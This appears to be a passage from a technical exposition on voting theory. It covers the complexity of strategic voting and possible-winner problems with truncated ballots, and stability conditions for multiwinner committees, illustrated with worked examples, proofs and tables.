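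Each missing ballot can save only one s′, so choosing q/3 sets takes q/3 ballots. The number of ballots also grows with q in the maximin and Copeland proofs, where each missing ballot lists p first and then ℓ − 1 candidates who stand for sets, so choosing all q/3 sets takes q/(3(ℓ − 1)) ballots. A fixed number of short ballots therefore cannot describe a solution to a large instance. A complete ranking has room for a candidate for every set, and under the single transferable vote one ballot can pass from one such candidate to the next as they drop out. The result thus depends on a limit on list length, because voters who were merely free to stop early could still submit complete rankings.

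The maximin result also depends on how one measures the contests. Han and colleagues use margins, so a missing ballot can hurt a rival by listing someone above that rival. If a candidate's score is instead the smallest number of supporters against any one rival, the best use of a missing ballot is a bullet vote for p, because it adds a supporter for p against every rival and none for anyone else. When voters may list as few names as they like, a single count with every missing ballot as a bullet vote for p is therefore enough to tell whether p can still win.

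The same shortcut works for scoring rules with pessimistic scoring. If every list must have exactly ℓ names, p should come first on each missing ballot, and the other ℓ − 1 places go to rivals. When these places all earn the same points, the problem can again be solved as a network flow. This method covers every scoring rule with two-name lists, whereas for a Borda count with complete rankings the problem is NP-complete even with two missing ballots. Han and colleagues leave open the case of longer lists whose lower places earn different points.

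## Strategic voting by leaving candidates off the list

If the people who have yet to vote want candidate p to win, it matters in practice whether their few ballots could elect p. *Manipulation* means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better result. One voter can do this alone, or a coalition can coordinate its ballots. In a *weighted* election, a voter with weight w counts as w identical voters, as a shareholder with w shares does. In an unweighted election, every ballot counts once. The standard model assumes that the other voters vote sincerely and that the manipulators know how all of them vote.

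Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can be manipulated in some elections. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began to study whether computational difficulty could be a barrier, since voters may fail to find a manipulating ballot if finding one is NP-hard. Researchers looked for this protection in elections with many candidates and one or two manipulators, and in elections with few candidates and a large coalition of weighted voters.

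Most studies of strategic voting assumed complete rankings, although leaving candidates off the list is an old tactic. According to a history of the subject quoted in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014), the French Academy dropped the Borda count partly because "voters had found how to manipulate the Borda rule" by truncating their lists.

### Naming only a favorite under Borda

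Three voters submit a > b > p > c, c > a > p > b and b > c > p > a. These ballots give a, b and c five Borda points each and p three points. The fourth voter's true preferences are p > a > b > c.

| Fourth ballot | p | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p > a > b > c | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | a |
| p alone, pessimistic scoring | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | p |
| p alone, average scoring | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | four-way tie |
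| p alone, optimistic scoring | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | a, b and c tie |

The voter cannot elect p with a complete ranking, because p gets at most six points and the voter's second choice then has seven. Under pessimistic scoring, the voter can withhold the two points the second choice would get by ranking only p. Narodytska and Walsh's three-candidate example of this doesn't work, because p ends with two points and each rival has three.

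They also mistakenly count the modified Borda count among the rules where truncation permits more strategic voting. The modified Borda count elects the same winners as optimistic scoring, and shortening a list doesn't help under this scheme, as in Kamwa's result. A manipulator therefore loses nothing by completing the list, adding p at the end if p is missing.

### Why elimination creates no new opportunity

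Narodytska and Walsh prove that if a coalition can elect a candidate p under the single transferable vote with one seat by casting truncated ballots, it can also do so with complete rankings. The coalition adds p to the end of any ballot that omits p, then ranks the remaining candidates below those already listed.

If p was already on the list, the added names never count, because p wins and so never drops out. If p was missing, the ballot now supports p from the moment it would have been exhausted. This takes no vote from any other candidate, so the same candidates drop out in the same order and p still wins. Moving p up a ballot, however, can make p lose under this rule, because it takes a vote from another candidate and can change who drops out next.

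Some of the Minneapolis voters in the survey had marked only a first choice to give their favorite an advantage. This doesn't help the favorite in an instant-runoff count, because a ballot's second choice is used only after the first is eliminated. According to Narodytska and Walsh, Tasmania requires voters to rank at least two candidates when there are three, and at least three when there are more, to prevent certain kinds of strategic voting. When one seat is filled by elimination, such a minimum can't stop a coalition from electing its candidate, because its members can always rank more candidates.

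### A Copeland cycle

Rules based on head-to-head contests do create new opportunities. Suppose three voters submit a > b > c > p, b > c > a > p and p > c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat p, each by 2 to 1.

A fourth voter who lists only p turns p's three defeats into ties without changing the cycle among the other candidates. Under the Copeland rule, which gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie, all four candidates then have 1.5 points, so p ties for first. A complete ranking can't get p this tie, because it must agree with at least one majority in the cycle and contradict at least one other, which becomes a 2 to 2 tie. Some rival then has a win and no defeats, and scores 2 points.

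### Finding the strategic ballot

The next table covers unweighted elections with any number of candidates. The Borda rows concern two manipulators and the other rows one.

| Rule | New opportunities | Complete rankings | Truncated ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, pessimistic | yes | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Borda, average | yes | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Modified Borda count | no | NP-hard | NP-hard |
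| Single transferable vote | no | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Copeland | yes | polynomial | polynomial |

Under pessimistic scoring, manipulators don't need to compute a strategy. Each lists only p, as in fallback voting, and if that fails, no other ballots will work. Manipulation stays computationally hard under average scoring because the existing proof for complete rankings includes a rival far ahead of p. Two manipulators can close the gap only if both rank p first and that rival alone in last place, so they have to submit complete rankings anyway.

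For Copeland, a greedy procedure finds the ballot. The manipulator ranks p first, then adds candidates one at a time, each time choosing one who can take the next place without overtaking p. With truncated ballots, the manipulator can stop as soon as no candidate has a higher score than p.

Narodytska and Walsh had to alter the Borda count to find a case in which truncation makes manipulation harder. In their variant, last place on a complete ranking earns two points, but an unranked candidate gets none. They construct elections in which a rival of the manipulators' preferred candidate wins if either of the two manipulators submits a complete ranking. It is therefore trivial to determine that manipulation with complete rankings is impossible, but deciding whether truncated ballots can succeed is NP-hard.

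### Weighted coalitions

Menon and Larson (2015), in *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*, extend the analysis to weighted coalitions under many more rules. They generalize the modified Borda count to other scoring rules by *rounding down*, which moves a short ballot down the scoring vector so that its last-ranked candidate earns the next-to-last score. They also consider *veto elimination*, which in each round removes the candidate with the most last places.

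| Rule | Complete rankings | Truncated ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | polynomial | polynomial |
| Anti-plurality, pessimistic or rounding down | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Anti-plurality, average | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Borda and other scoring rules, pessimistic | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Borda and other scoring rules, rounding down or average | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximin | NP-complete | polynomial |
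| Copeland, if a tie earns less than a win | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Instant-runoff, plurality with a runoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto elimination, fixed number of candidates | polynomial | polynomial |

The problems marked NP-complete are already hard with three candidates, except under maximin, which needs four. Menon and Larson point out in *Computational Aspects of Strategic Behaviour in Elections with Top-Truncated Ballots* that hardness for three candidates doesn't automatically extend to larger fields. The entry for veto elimination assumes that p must win alone. If a tie is enough, the problem is NP-complete for both kinds of ballot.

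Maximin becomes computationally easy to manipulate because, when scores count supporters, the coalition's best ballot ranks only its preferred candidate, p, as with missing ballots. With complete rankings, the coalition has to put someone second, and that candidate gains supporters against everyone ranked lower. This argument fails if scores use margins, although Menon and Larson present maximin as a rule that becomes easier for reasons unrelated to the choice of scoring scheme.

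Copeland remains computationally hard to manipulate when voters may leave candidates unranked, but the earlier proofs no longer work. With three candidates, p, a and b, those proofs require the coalition to split its weight equally between p > a > b and p > b > a, which members can avoid by listing only p. Narodytska and Walsh proved hardness for four candidates and conjectured it for three. Menon and Larson proved the conjecture using an election in which a starts ahead of b.

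1. The starting point is a list of whole numbers that add up to 2K. The problem is to find two separate groups of these numbers whose sums differ by exactly K, which is NP-complete.
2. One voter of weight 3K ranks a > b > p, and one of weight K ranks b > a > p. So a leads b by 2K, and both lead p by 4K.
3. Each number becomes a coalition member with twice that weight, which makes 4K in total. If all of them put p first, p ties with both rivals.
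4. Whoever wins the contest between a and b now has a win and a tie, while p has two ties. So p can win only if a and b tie as well.
5. The members who rank b second must therefore outweigh those who rank a second by exactly 2K. The others may list only p.

Bullet votes for p don't affect the contest between a and b, so they alone can't close a's lead over b. If a tie earned as much as a win, p would win without any balancing, and the problem would be easy.

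Truncation doesn't help a coalition that only wants to stop some candidate h from winning, provided the rule elects the candidate with the highest score and more support never lowers a score. If truncated ballots make another candidate, c, finish ahead of h, then complete rankings with c first and h last do so too. For scoring rules, maximin and Copeland with a fixed number of candidates, this manipulation problem can be solved in polynomial time with either truncated or complete ballots.

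These results have a common explanation. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2015) observes that electoral control can't become easier when voters may leave candidates tied, which is also why hardness carries over from Bucklin to fallback voting. Manipulators, unlike the chair, cast ballots themselves, so truncation can make their problem easier by giving them more ways to vote, or harder by adding new elections they must deal with.

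### Voters along a line

The harder elections matter most when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that candidates can be placed along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favorite. Many manipulation problems that are NP-complete in general can be solved in polynomial time under such preferences, but manipulating instant-runoff voting remains hard with three candidates.

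In a Borda count with candidate a on the left, p in the middle and b on the right, no complete ranking can put p last. Each ballot therefore gives p at least half as many points as a and b get together, so at most one of them can be ahead of p. Every member of a coalition trying to elect p should rank p first and that rival last.

A ballot that lists only a breaks this pattern. Under optimistic scoring, it gives 2 points to a and 1 each to p and b, so a and b together get three times as many points as p. Both rivals can now be ahead of p at once. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use this to prove that the problem is NP-complete, by a reduction from the partition problem.

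1. The whole numbers in the partition problem add up to 2K, so each of the two parts must add up to K.
2. One voter of weight 3K lists only a, and another of weight 3K lists only b. Candidates a and b then have 9K points each, and p has 6K.
3. Each number becomes the weight of one coalition member. If all of them put p first, p reaches 10K, so a and b can each afford at most K more points.
4. A member who ranks a second gives a point to a for each unit of weight, and one who ranks b second does the same for b. A member who lists only p gives points to both.
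5. The coalition therefore hands out at least 2K points to the two rivals, who have room for exactly 2K. Nobody can list only p, and the second places must split the weight into two parts of K.

Narodytska and Walsh had already used this election for the modified Borda count with unrestricted preferences. All its ballots happen to fit the line.

In *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, Menon and Larson (2015) show that hardness returns under several other rules and for weighted bribery, where the briber may rewrite a limited number of ballots. The table gives the results for weighted coalitions and three candidates, including the Borda results of Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra.

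| Rule | Complete, any preferences | Complete, single-peaked | Truncated, single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, pessimistic | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Borda, optimistic or average | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Copeland, if a tie earns less than a win | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Veto elimination, p must win alone | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

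Veto elimination is the exception among these rules, because manipulation with truncated ballots is easy in general but hard when preferences are single-peaked. In the hardness proof, the candidates are ordered a, b, p on a line, and the coalition must get b eliminated first so that p can then beat a. Without the restriction, every member could vote p > a > b. That ranking is not single-peaked on this line, so the members must divide their weight exactly between bullet votes for a and bullet votes for p.

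Menon and Larson present this as a counterexample to a conjecture that manipulation of natural rules doesn't become harder when preferences are single-peaked, although they acknowledge that the conjecture concerned complete rankings. The hardness here comes from requiring the manipulators to cast single-peaked ballots. A real coalition that is willing to misstate its preferences could ignore this requirement.

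### Which short lists fit the line

Whether hardness returns also depends on how the line is extended to truncated ballots. Menon and Larson let a voter rank the candidates in one stretch of the line and leave everyone outside it tied in last place. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties*, object that this is not the standard definition, which requires support to decrease strictly with distance from the favorite on each side. At most two candidates can then tie at any level, one from each side.

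Under that definition, the voter in the Borda proof who lists only a is not single-peaked, because p and b are on the same side of a and can't tie. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that if a scoring rule is easy to manipulate when single-peaked voters rank everyone, it stays easy when they may also use the ties this definition allows. They prove the same for Copeland and, when p must be the only winner, for veto elimination.

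The proof for Copeland replaces each ballot with two complete rankings that break its ties in opposite directions along the line. This doubles every margin and keeps all the ballots single-peaked, so the algorithm for complete rankings still works.

Their definition matches the classical theory better, in which single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. In the nine ballots used earlier, four voters list only a, three list b > c, and two list only c. These ballots fit Menon and Larson's model with the candidates in alphabetical order, yet they produce a majority cycle in which a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4.

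The standard definition excludes nearly all real short lists. It allows at most two candidates to tie for last, so a voter in an eleven-candidate race would have to rank at least nine. Menon and Larson's model is more realistic for voters who rank two or three names along a political spectrum.

Menon and Larson cite an earlier proof that, even with complete rankings, a single voter who doesn't fit the line makes weighted manipulation NP-complete again for every three-candidate scoring rule except plurality.

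### Hard cases and typical elections

Both papers acknowledge that worst-case hardness may be a poor guide to how difficult manipulation is in practice, and Narodytska and Walsh cite several studies suggesting it is often easy on average.

Menon and Larson add that the difficulty in weighted elections often seems to come from the weights. In the Borda and Copeland proofs above, the coalition has to balance weights exactly. When everyone has one vote, the members only need to decide how many of them cast each kind of ballot. With three candidates, the sensible ballots are p alone, p > a > b and p > b > a. A coalition of 100 can divide itself among these in 5,151 ways, which a computer can check quickly. Even with unequal weights, a standard algorithm solves the partition problem quickly unless the weights are very large.

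Narodytska and Walsh also tested unweighted Borda elections. They generated 100 elections for each setting by drawing 32 or 64 ballots at random from real data sets with 8 to 100 candidates, then searched for the smallest coalition that could succeed. The average time was under 100 seconds in every setting, though the averages leave out elections that the program failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

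In the table, the coalition shrinks sharply as its lists get longer under pessimistic scoring, but its size changes much less under the modified count. The labels for the two scoring rules are probably swapped, because only the modified count gives a favorite more points for a longer list.

*Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) notes that finding a strategic vote under the single transferable vote is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unbounded. Public elections have few candidates, and *Simpler Than You Think* gives algorithms that compute optimal strategies for them, including when ballots are capped in length or list only one name. A cap can require a campaign to find more voters, because one ballot can no longer help several candidates in turn as they are eliminated.

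## Committees that no group wants to change

Even when everyone votes sincerely in an election for several seats, a large group of voters may agree on a candidate and still end up with nobody they support on the committee. Researchers have proposed conditions that a committee should meet to rule this out. Truncation makes some of these conditions easier to satisfy but one of them harder to compute.

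### Representation with approval ballots

Suppose n voters elect a committee of k members. If the voters split into k equal groups with different favorites, each group has n/k voters, so a group of that size has a fair claim to a seat. A committee provides *justified representation* if every group of at least n/k voters who approve a common candidate includes at least one voter who approves an elected candidate. This condition is fairly weak because only one voter in each group needs to approve a winner.

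A committee that provides justified representation always exists. *Greedy approval voting* elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside the voters who approve that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters until the committee is full. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) proves that this method always finds such a committee. Suppose there are n voters and k seats, and n/k voters who all approve a candidate c approve nobody on the committee. These voters were never set aside, so c had at least n/k approvals in every round. The candidate elected in each round had at least as many, so each round set aside at least n/k voters. After k rounds no voters would be left, which contradicts the fact that c's n/k supporters were never set aside.

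The procedure runs in polynomial time, and so does a check of any proposed committee. The check only needs to count, for each candidate without a seat, the supporters who approve no committee member.

### Local stability for rankings

Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, adapt this idea to ranked ballots. A voter *objects* to a committee in favor of an outside candidate c if the voter prefers c to every member. The committee is *locally stable* for a quota q if no outside candidate has q or more voters objecting in that candidate's favor. Common choices for q are the Hare quota (n/k rounded up) and the Droop quota (⌊n/(k+1)⌋ + 1), which the single transferable vote also uses.

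A voter who ranks the candidates can object to a committee that includes their second choice but not their first, whereas a voter who casts an approval ballot has no complaint as long as the committee includes any candidate they approve.

If unranked candidates are tied below the listed ones, a voter objects in favor of c exactly when they list c and rank no committee member above c. If the listed candidates are also tied with each other, the ballot is an approval ballot, and the voter objects only if they approve c but no committee member. For approval ballots, local stability with the Hare quota is therefore equivalent to justified representation.

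### Twenty voters and five seats

Unlike justified representation, local stability cannot always be achieved. Aziz and colleagues prove this with a family of elections in which voters rank every candidate. The smallest has 20 voters, eight candidates and five seats, and the proof for it depends only on the top of each ranking. Here are the same preferences as truncated ballots.

| Number of voters | List |
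|---|---|
| 4 | a > b |
| 4 | b > a |
| 2 | x > y > z |
| 2 | y > z > x |
| 2 | z > x > y |
| 2 | x′ > y′ > z′ |
| 2 | y′ > z′ > x′ |
| 2 | z′ > x′ > y′ |

Both quotas are four. A stable committee would have to include at least two of x, y and z. If it had only x of the three, the two voters who list y > z > x and the two who list z > x > y would all prefer z to every member. By symmetry, having only y or only z would also fail, as would having none of the three. The other triple needs two seats for the same reason. That leaves one seat for a and b, and whichever gets it, the four voters who list the other first would object.

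Small changes to the ballots remove the problem.

| Ballots | Stable committee |
|---|---|
| As above | none |
| Only the first two names on each list | none |
| Only the first name on each list | a, b and any three others |
| The same names without any order | a, x, x′ and any two others |

Cutting the lists to two names doesn't help, because the objections to a committee with only x come from voters who rank z first or second. With one name per ballot, a committee is stable if it includes every candidate whom at least q voters list, and there are at most k such candidates. If the ballots didn't rank the names, every voter in the last row would approve someone on the committee.

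The failure therefore comes from the order of names within the lists, which requires lists of at least two names. Short lists alone neither cause nor prevent it. In this election, raising the quota from four to five is enough to remove the failure. The committee of a, x, y, x′ and y′ is then stable, because the largest group that objects to it is the four voters who list b > a.

### Why stable committees are hard to find

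Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether an election has a locally stable committee is NP-complete under the Droop quota. They reduce from *vertex cover*, the problem of deciding whether a graph has t vertices that together touch every edge. Vertex cover is NP-complete even when every vertex has exactly three edges, so that a graph with r vertices has 1.5r edges. The case t ≥ r − 1 is trivial because any r − 1 vertices touch every edge.

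1. Each vertex becomes a candidate. For each edge between u and v, one voter lists u > v and another lists v > u.
2. There are also 1.5r separate triples of candidates, each with six voters who list them as in the example. This makes 12r voters in all.
3. The committee has 3r + t seats, which gives a quota of four.

The triples need two seats each, or 3r in total, which leaves at most t seats for vertices. Suppose an edge joins u and v, but neither is on the committee. Then the three voters who list u first and the voter who lists v > u all object in favor of u, and these four meet the quota.

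If t vertices cover every edge, the committee can include them along with the x and the y of each triple. Every voter then has their first or second choice on the committee, so they can object only in favor of their first choice. No candidate is the first choice of more than three voters, so the committee is stable.

The argument uses only the first two names on each ballot, so deciding whether a stable committee exists is NP-complete even if no voter lists more than two candidates. If every voter lists just one, a stable committee always exists. In an ordinary election, a computer can still try every committee. There are 167,960 ways to fill nine seats from twenty candidates, and checking each committee only requires counting the objectors for each candidate outside it.

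Checking whether a committee is stable becomes hard under a stronger condition that Aziz and colleagues call *full local stability*. Local stability guarantees large groups little. For example, if all voters have the same ranking, a committee with their favorite and their k − 1 least preferred candidates is locally stable. Under full local stability, a group of more than ℓn/(k+1) voters can object by proposing a set of ℓ candidates. Each voter in the group compares this set with their ℓ favorite committee members, best with best, second with second and so on, and must find it at least as good in every comparison and better in at least one.

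Suppose 16 voters fill four seats. Eight list x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₄, four list y₁ > y₂ > y₃ > y₄ and four list z₁ > z₂ > z₃ > z₄. A locally stable committee needs only x₁, y₁ and z₁, and the last seat can go to anyone. Full local stability also requires x₂, so half of the voters get half of the seats. Deciding whether a given committee is fully locally stable is coNP-complete. The proof uses long rankings, so it does not show how hard the check is when rankings are short.

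### Objections and completions

Any way of completing the lists in the 20-voter election still leaves it without a stable committee. This follows from a general fact about truncated ballots: *a committee that is locally stable for some completion of the ballots is locally stable for the ballots themselves.*

To prove it, suppose that q voters object to the committee in favor of c on their truncated ballots. Each of them ranks c and places every committee member below c or leaves that member unranked. Every completion adds the unranked candidates below the ranked ones, so these voters still prefer c to every member. The objection therefore holds in every completion, so a committee that faces no objection in some completion faces none on the truncated ballots.

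The converse also holds. A committee that is stable for the truncated ballots remains stable if we complete each ballot by putting the unranked committee members directly below the voter's list, followed by everyone else. No new objections arise, because no unranked outsider is placed above all the members.

A committee is thus locally stable on truncated ballots exactly when it is stable in at least one completion, much as a possible winner is one that wins in at least one completion. Truncation can remove objections but can't create any. If the 20 voters list only their first choices, the committee of a, b, x, y and z is stable, although six voters list none of its members. All six would object in favor of z′ if they submitted their full lists.

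A cautious election organizer might want a committee that is stable in every completion, which is also easy to check. A voter could turn out to prefer an outside candidate c to the whole committee unless the voter's list has a member above c. The committee is therefore stable in every completion exactly when, for each outside candidate c, fewer than q voters have no member above c on their lists. With the one-name ballots, the committee of a, b, x, y and z fails this test because none of the six supporters of the second triple lists a member above z′.

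### Five candidates are enough for a majority

With a single seat and a quota of half the voters, majority cycles can make local stability impossible. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine asked how many candidates a committee needs to avoid this. They defined a *Condorcet winning set* as a set of candidates such that no majority of voters prefers the same outsider to all its members.

*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with six voters and candidates 1 to 6. The first voter ranks the candidates in numerical order, and each later voter moves the previous voter's first choice to last place. Whichever candidate wins, five of the six voters prefer the same other candidate. But if 3 and 6 win together, at most two voters prefer any given other candidate to both.

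Some elections need a committee of three, and the smallest such election has six voters and six candidates. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved that a committee of about log₂ m always suffices when m candidates are running. Charikar and colleagues showed that six members suffice for any m, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) lowered this to five. It is unknown whether three or four would suffice in every election. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four are enough when voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters prefer nearer candidates.

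*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the five-candidate proof, which uses a probability distribution D over the candidates. A candidate's *rank* on a ballot is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to one drawn at random from D.

1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, a fixed-point theorem supplies a distribution D under which no candidate has a rank above t on more than a share 1 − t of the ballots.
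2. Now draw k candidates from D. A draw *covers* a voter if every candidate whom the voter likes better than the one drawn has a rank above t. Each draw covers a given voter with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws miss the voter with probability at most tᵏ. Some set of at most k candidates therefore misses no more than a share tᵏ of the voters.
3. If a voter prefers an outsider to the whole set, then either the set misses this voter or the outsider's rank on the ballot is above t. At most a share 1 − t + tᵏ of the voters can be in this position.

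For k = 5 and t ≈ 0.67, the bound is 46.5%, which is less than half. For k = 4, the best choice of t gives 52.8%, so a proof for four candidates would need a different argument.

For larger committees, a refinement of the argument gives a committee of k members where at most 4.91/k of the voters object in favor of any one outsider. With 50 seats, this is just under 10%. Local stability with the Hare quota requires less than 1/k, or 2%, so the guarantee allows groups of objectors about five times as large.

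### Which definition survives truncation

All these results assume that every voter ranks all the candidates strictly. They carry over to truncated ballots if a winning set is defined by its objectors, as it is in both Charikar papers. The theorem gives five candidates for any completion of the ballots, and by the previous argument, truncation can only reduce the number of voters who object to them. The planar bound of four also carries over if each voter lists the nearest candidates in order of distance, because the ballots can then be completed by ranking the remaining candidates by distance.

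Song and colleagues instead count supporters, requiring in their formal definition that enough voters prefer some member of the set to the outsider. With complete rankings, this is equivalent to counting objectors, since every voter who doesn't object prefers some member. On truncated ballots, a voter who ranks neither the outsider nor any member counts as neither an objector nor a supporter. Requiring enough supporters then amounts to requiring stability in every completion, which no fixed number of candidates can guarantee. If 100 voters each list a different candidate, a set needs 50 members before half of the voters prefer one of them to any given outsider.

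Counting objectors also has a weakness. Suppose 40 of 100 voters list only c, and the other 60 each list a different candidate. Any five of those 60 candidates form a winning set, because only 40 voters object in favor of c. Yet only five voters prefer a member of the set to c. With complete rankings, the 60 voters who don't object would all prefer some member to c.

*Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) avoids this weakness by comparing the two groups directly. In its weaker version, at least as many voters must prefer some member to the outsider as prefer the outsider to every member, so c's 40 supporters would defeat the set of five. The paper studies the assignment of objects to people, who are indifferent between any two assignments that give them the same object. It proves that two assignments always suffice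 if people rank the objects, with or without ties. It also notes that the bounds of six and five don't apply once voters can be indifferent. For truncated ballots in an ordinary election, the five-candidate theorem therefore guarantees only that fewer than half of all voters have stated an objection.

### Gehrlein stability

Under local stability, voters can object to a committee only if they prefer an outsider to every member. Scriven and Kohli (2026), in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*, place this condition at one end of a scale that varies the share of members to whom voters must prefer the outsider. At the other end, a majority can object if it prefers the outsider to a single member.

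This second condition comes from William Gehrlein. A committee is *weakly Gehrlein-stable* if no outsider beats any member head to head, and *strongly Gehrlein-stable* if every member beats every outsider. With one seat, the only member of a strongly stable committee is a Condorcet winner.

Gehrlein stability favors majorities. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, 1,000 voters choose ten of 20 candidates. If 501 voters rank the candidates from c₁ to c₂₀ and 499 rank them in reverse, the only stable committee consists of c₁ to c₁₀. The result is the same if everyone lists only their ten favorites. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend Gehrlein stability for shortlisting rather than for electing a representative body.

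Scriven and Kohli show that strong Gehrlein stability can be restated as the absence of objections, where an objection is a group of at least half the voters who all prefer the same outsider to the same member. On truncated ballots, this condition is weaker than requiring every member to beat every outsider. If there are three candidates and each of three voters lists a different one, there is no objection because only one voter prefers any given outsider to a given member, but every pair is tied, so no member beats an outsider. The results below use head-to-head margins.

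Strongly stable committees are easy to find even when some pairs tie. We can draw an arrow from a to b whenever a beats or ties b. If b is on a strongly stable committee, a must be on it too, since otherwise b would have to beat a. The same reasoning applies along any path of arrows, so candidates who can reach one another must be either all on the committee or all off it. These blocks can be ordered so that everyone in an earlier block beats everyone in a later one. A strongly stable committee consists of the first few blocks, so one exists exactly when the first few blocks contain k candidates in total, and it is unique.

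If no pair ties, weak and strong stability coincide, so the same algorithm works for both. With ties, deciding whether a weakly stable committee exists is NP-complete. The proof by Aziz and colleagues starts from a knapsack problem in which each item has a whole-number weight and some items require others. The problem is to choose items with a total weight of exactly t while including every item that the chosen ones require.

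1. An item of weight w becomes a group of 3w candidates with a cycle of majorities running through the whole group.
2. If one item requires another, every candidate in the required item's group beats every candidate in the other group.
3. All other pairs tie, and the committee has 3t seats.

A stable committee can't split a group, because some excluded candidate in the group's cycle would beat a member. It must also include the group of every required item. Ties impose no further conditions, so the stable committees correspond exactly to the solutions of the knapsack problem. Aziz and colleagues use groups of w candidates, but their proof fails for w = 2 because two candidates can't form a cycle. Tripling the weights, so that each group has 3w candidates, repairs the proof.

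### The hard case with an odd number of voters

When every voter submits a complete ranking, pairwise ties are impossible with an odd number of voters, so the hard case can arise only with an even number. Truncated ballots allow ties with an odd number too, so the hard case is no longer ruled out there.

Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. The majorities form a cycle, so no committee of two is Gehrlein-stable. If the same voters list only their favorites, every pair of candidates ties. All three possible committees of two are then weakly stable, and none is strongly stable.

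The ties also make the problem computationally hard again. Ballots with at most two names can reproduce any pattern of majorities and ties, as in the hardness proof for Kemeny rankings, so they can reproduce the knapsack election. If the number of voters is even, adding a voter who lists only a new candidate makes it odd. Every original candidate appears on more ballots than the new one and beats the new one. The new candidate therefore can't be on a weakly stable committee unless all the original candidates are, so the problem stays the same.

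| Does a Gehrlein-stable committee exist? | Complete, odd number of voters | Complete, even number | Truncated, odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Weak version | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

As with local stability, the difficulty arises only when some voters list at least two candidates. If every voter casts a bullet vote, the k candidates with the most votes form a weakly stable committee.

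### Stable committees along a line

Single-peaked preferences guarantee both local stability and Gehrlein stability when an odd number of voters submit complete rankings. If voters truncate their rankings, single-peaked preferences still guarantee local stability but not Gehrlein stability.

With complete single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, the majority relation has no cycle, and the top k candidates in the majority order form a Gehrlein-stable committee. But truncated ballots can produce a cycle even if every voter lists consecutive candidates on the line. In the earlier nine-voter election, four voters list only a, three list b > c and two list only c. The majorities form a cycle, so no committee of one or two members is Gehrlein-stable.

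A locally stable committee is easy to construct. Aziz and colleagues arrange the voters by the position of their favorites on the line and elect the favorites of voters q, 2q, …, kq, where q is the Droop quota. If this picks a candidate more than once, any other candidates can fill the spare seats. An outsider between two neighboring winners can attract only voters whose favorites lie between them, of whom there are at most q − 1. The same limit holds at either end of the line.

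This method also works for truncated ballots, because a voter who has ranked one stretch of the line can always complete the ranking by moving outward from it. The committee is stable for the completed rankings and therefore for the original ballots. In the nine-voter election with two seats, q is four, and the fourth and eighth voters' favorites are a and c. Only the three supporters of b object to this committee. The method uses only each voter's first choice, so voters lose nothing here by ranking only one alternative.

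### When voters have not seen every candidate

So far an unranked candidate has counted as worse than every ranked one. This assumption is wrong for online platforms for public discussion. On Polis, which the government of Taiwan has used to consult citizens, participants submit comments and vote to agree or disagree with those of others. The comments are the candidates, and a committee is a small set of comments that summarizes the discussion. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments but voted on an average of only 10.57 each, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022). Counting the missing votes as disapproval would penalize a comment because the platform showed it to few people.

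In *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) distinguish the candidates a voter disapproves of from those whose status is unknown. They ask whether a given committee provides justified representation under at least one completion of the ballots, and whether it does under every completion. Both questions can be answered in polynomial time, because checking one well-chosen completion is enough for each.

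- To see whether the committee *could* be representative, assume that voters with an unknown candidate on the committee approve all their unknown candidates, and that all other voters approve none of theirs.
- To see whether it *certainly* is, assume that all voters approve every unknown candidate outside the committee and none on it.

Deciding whether a committee could win can be harder than deciding whether it could be representative. The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of. Deciding whether a committee could win under this rule is NP-complete for some fixed committee sizes, even though the winners are easy to compute for any fixed size once all votes are known.

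The test for certainty is too strict to be very useful on Polis. If each participant has voted on 5% of the comments, there will usually be some comment that a large unrepresented group hasn't seen and might approve. The platform therefore has to gather more votes, and Halpern and colleagues study which comments it should show to each participant.

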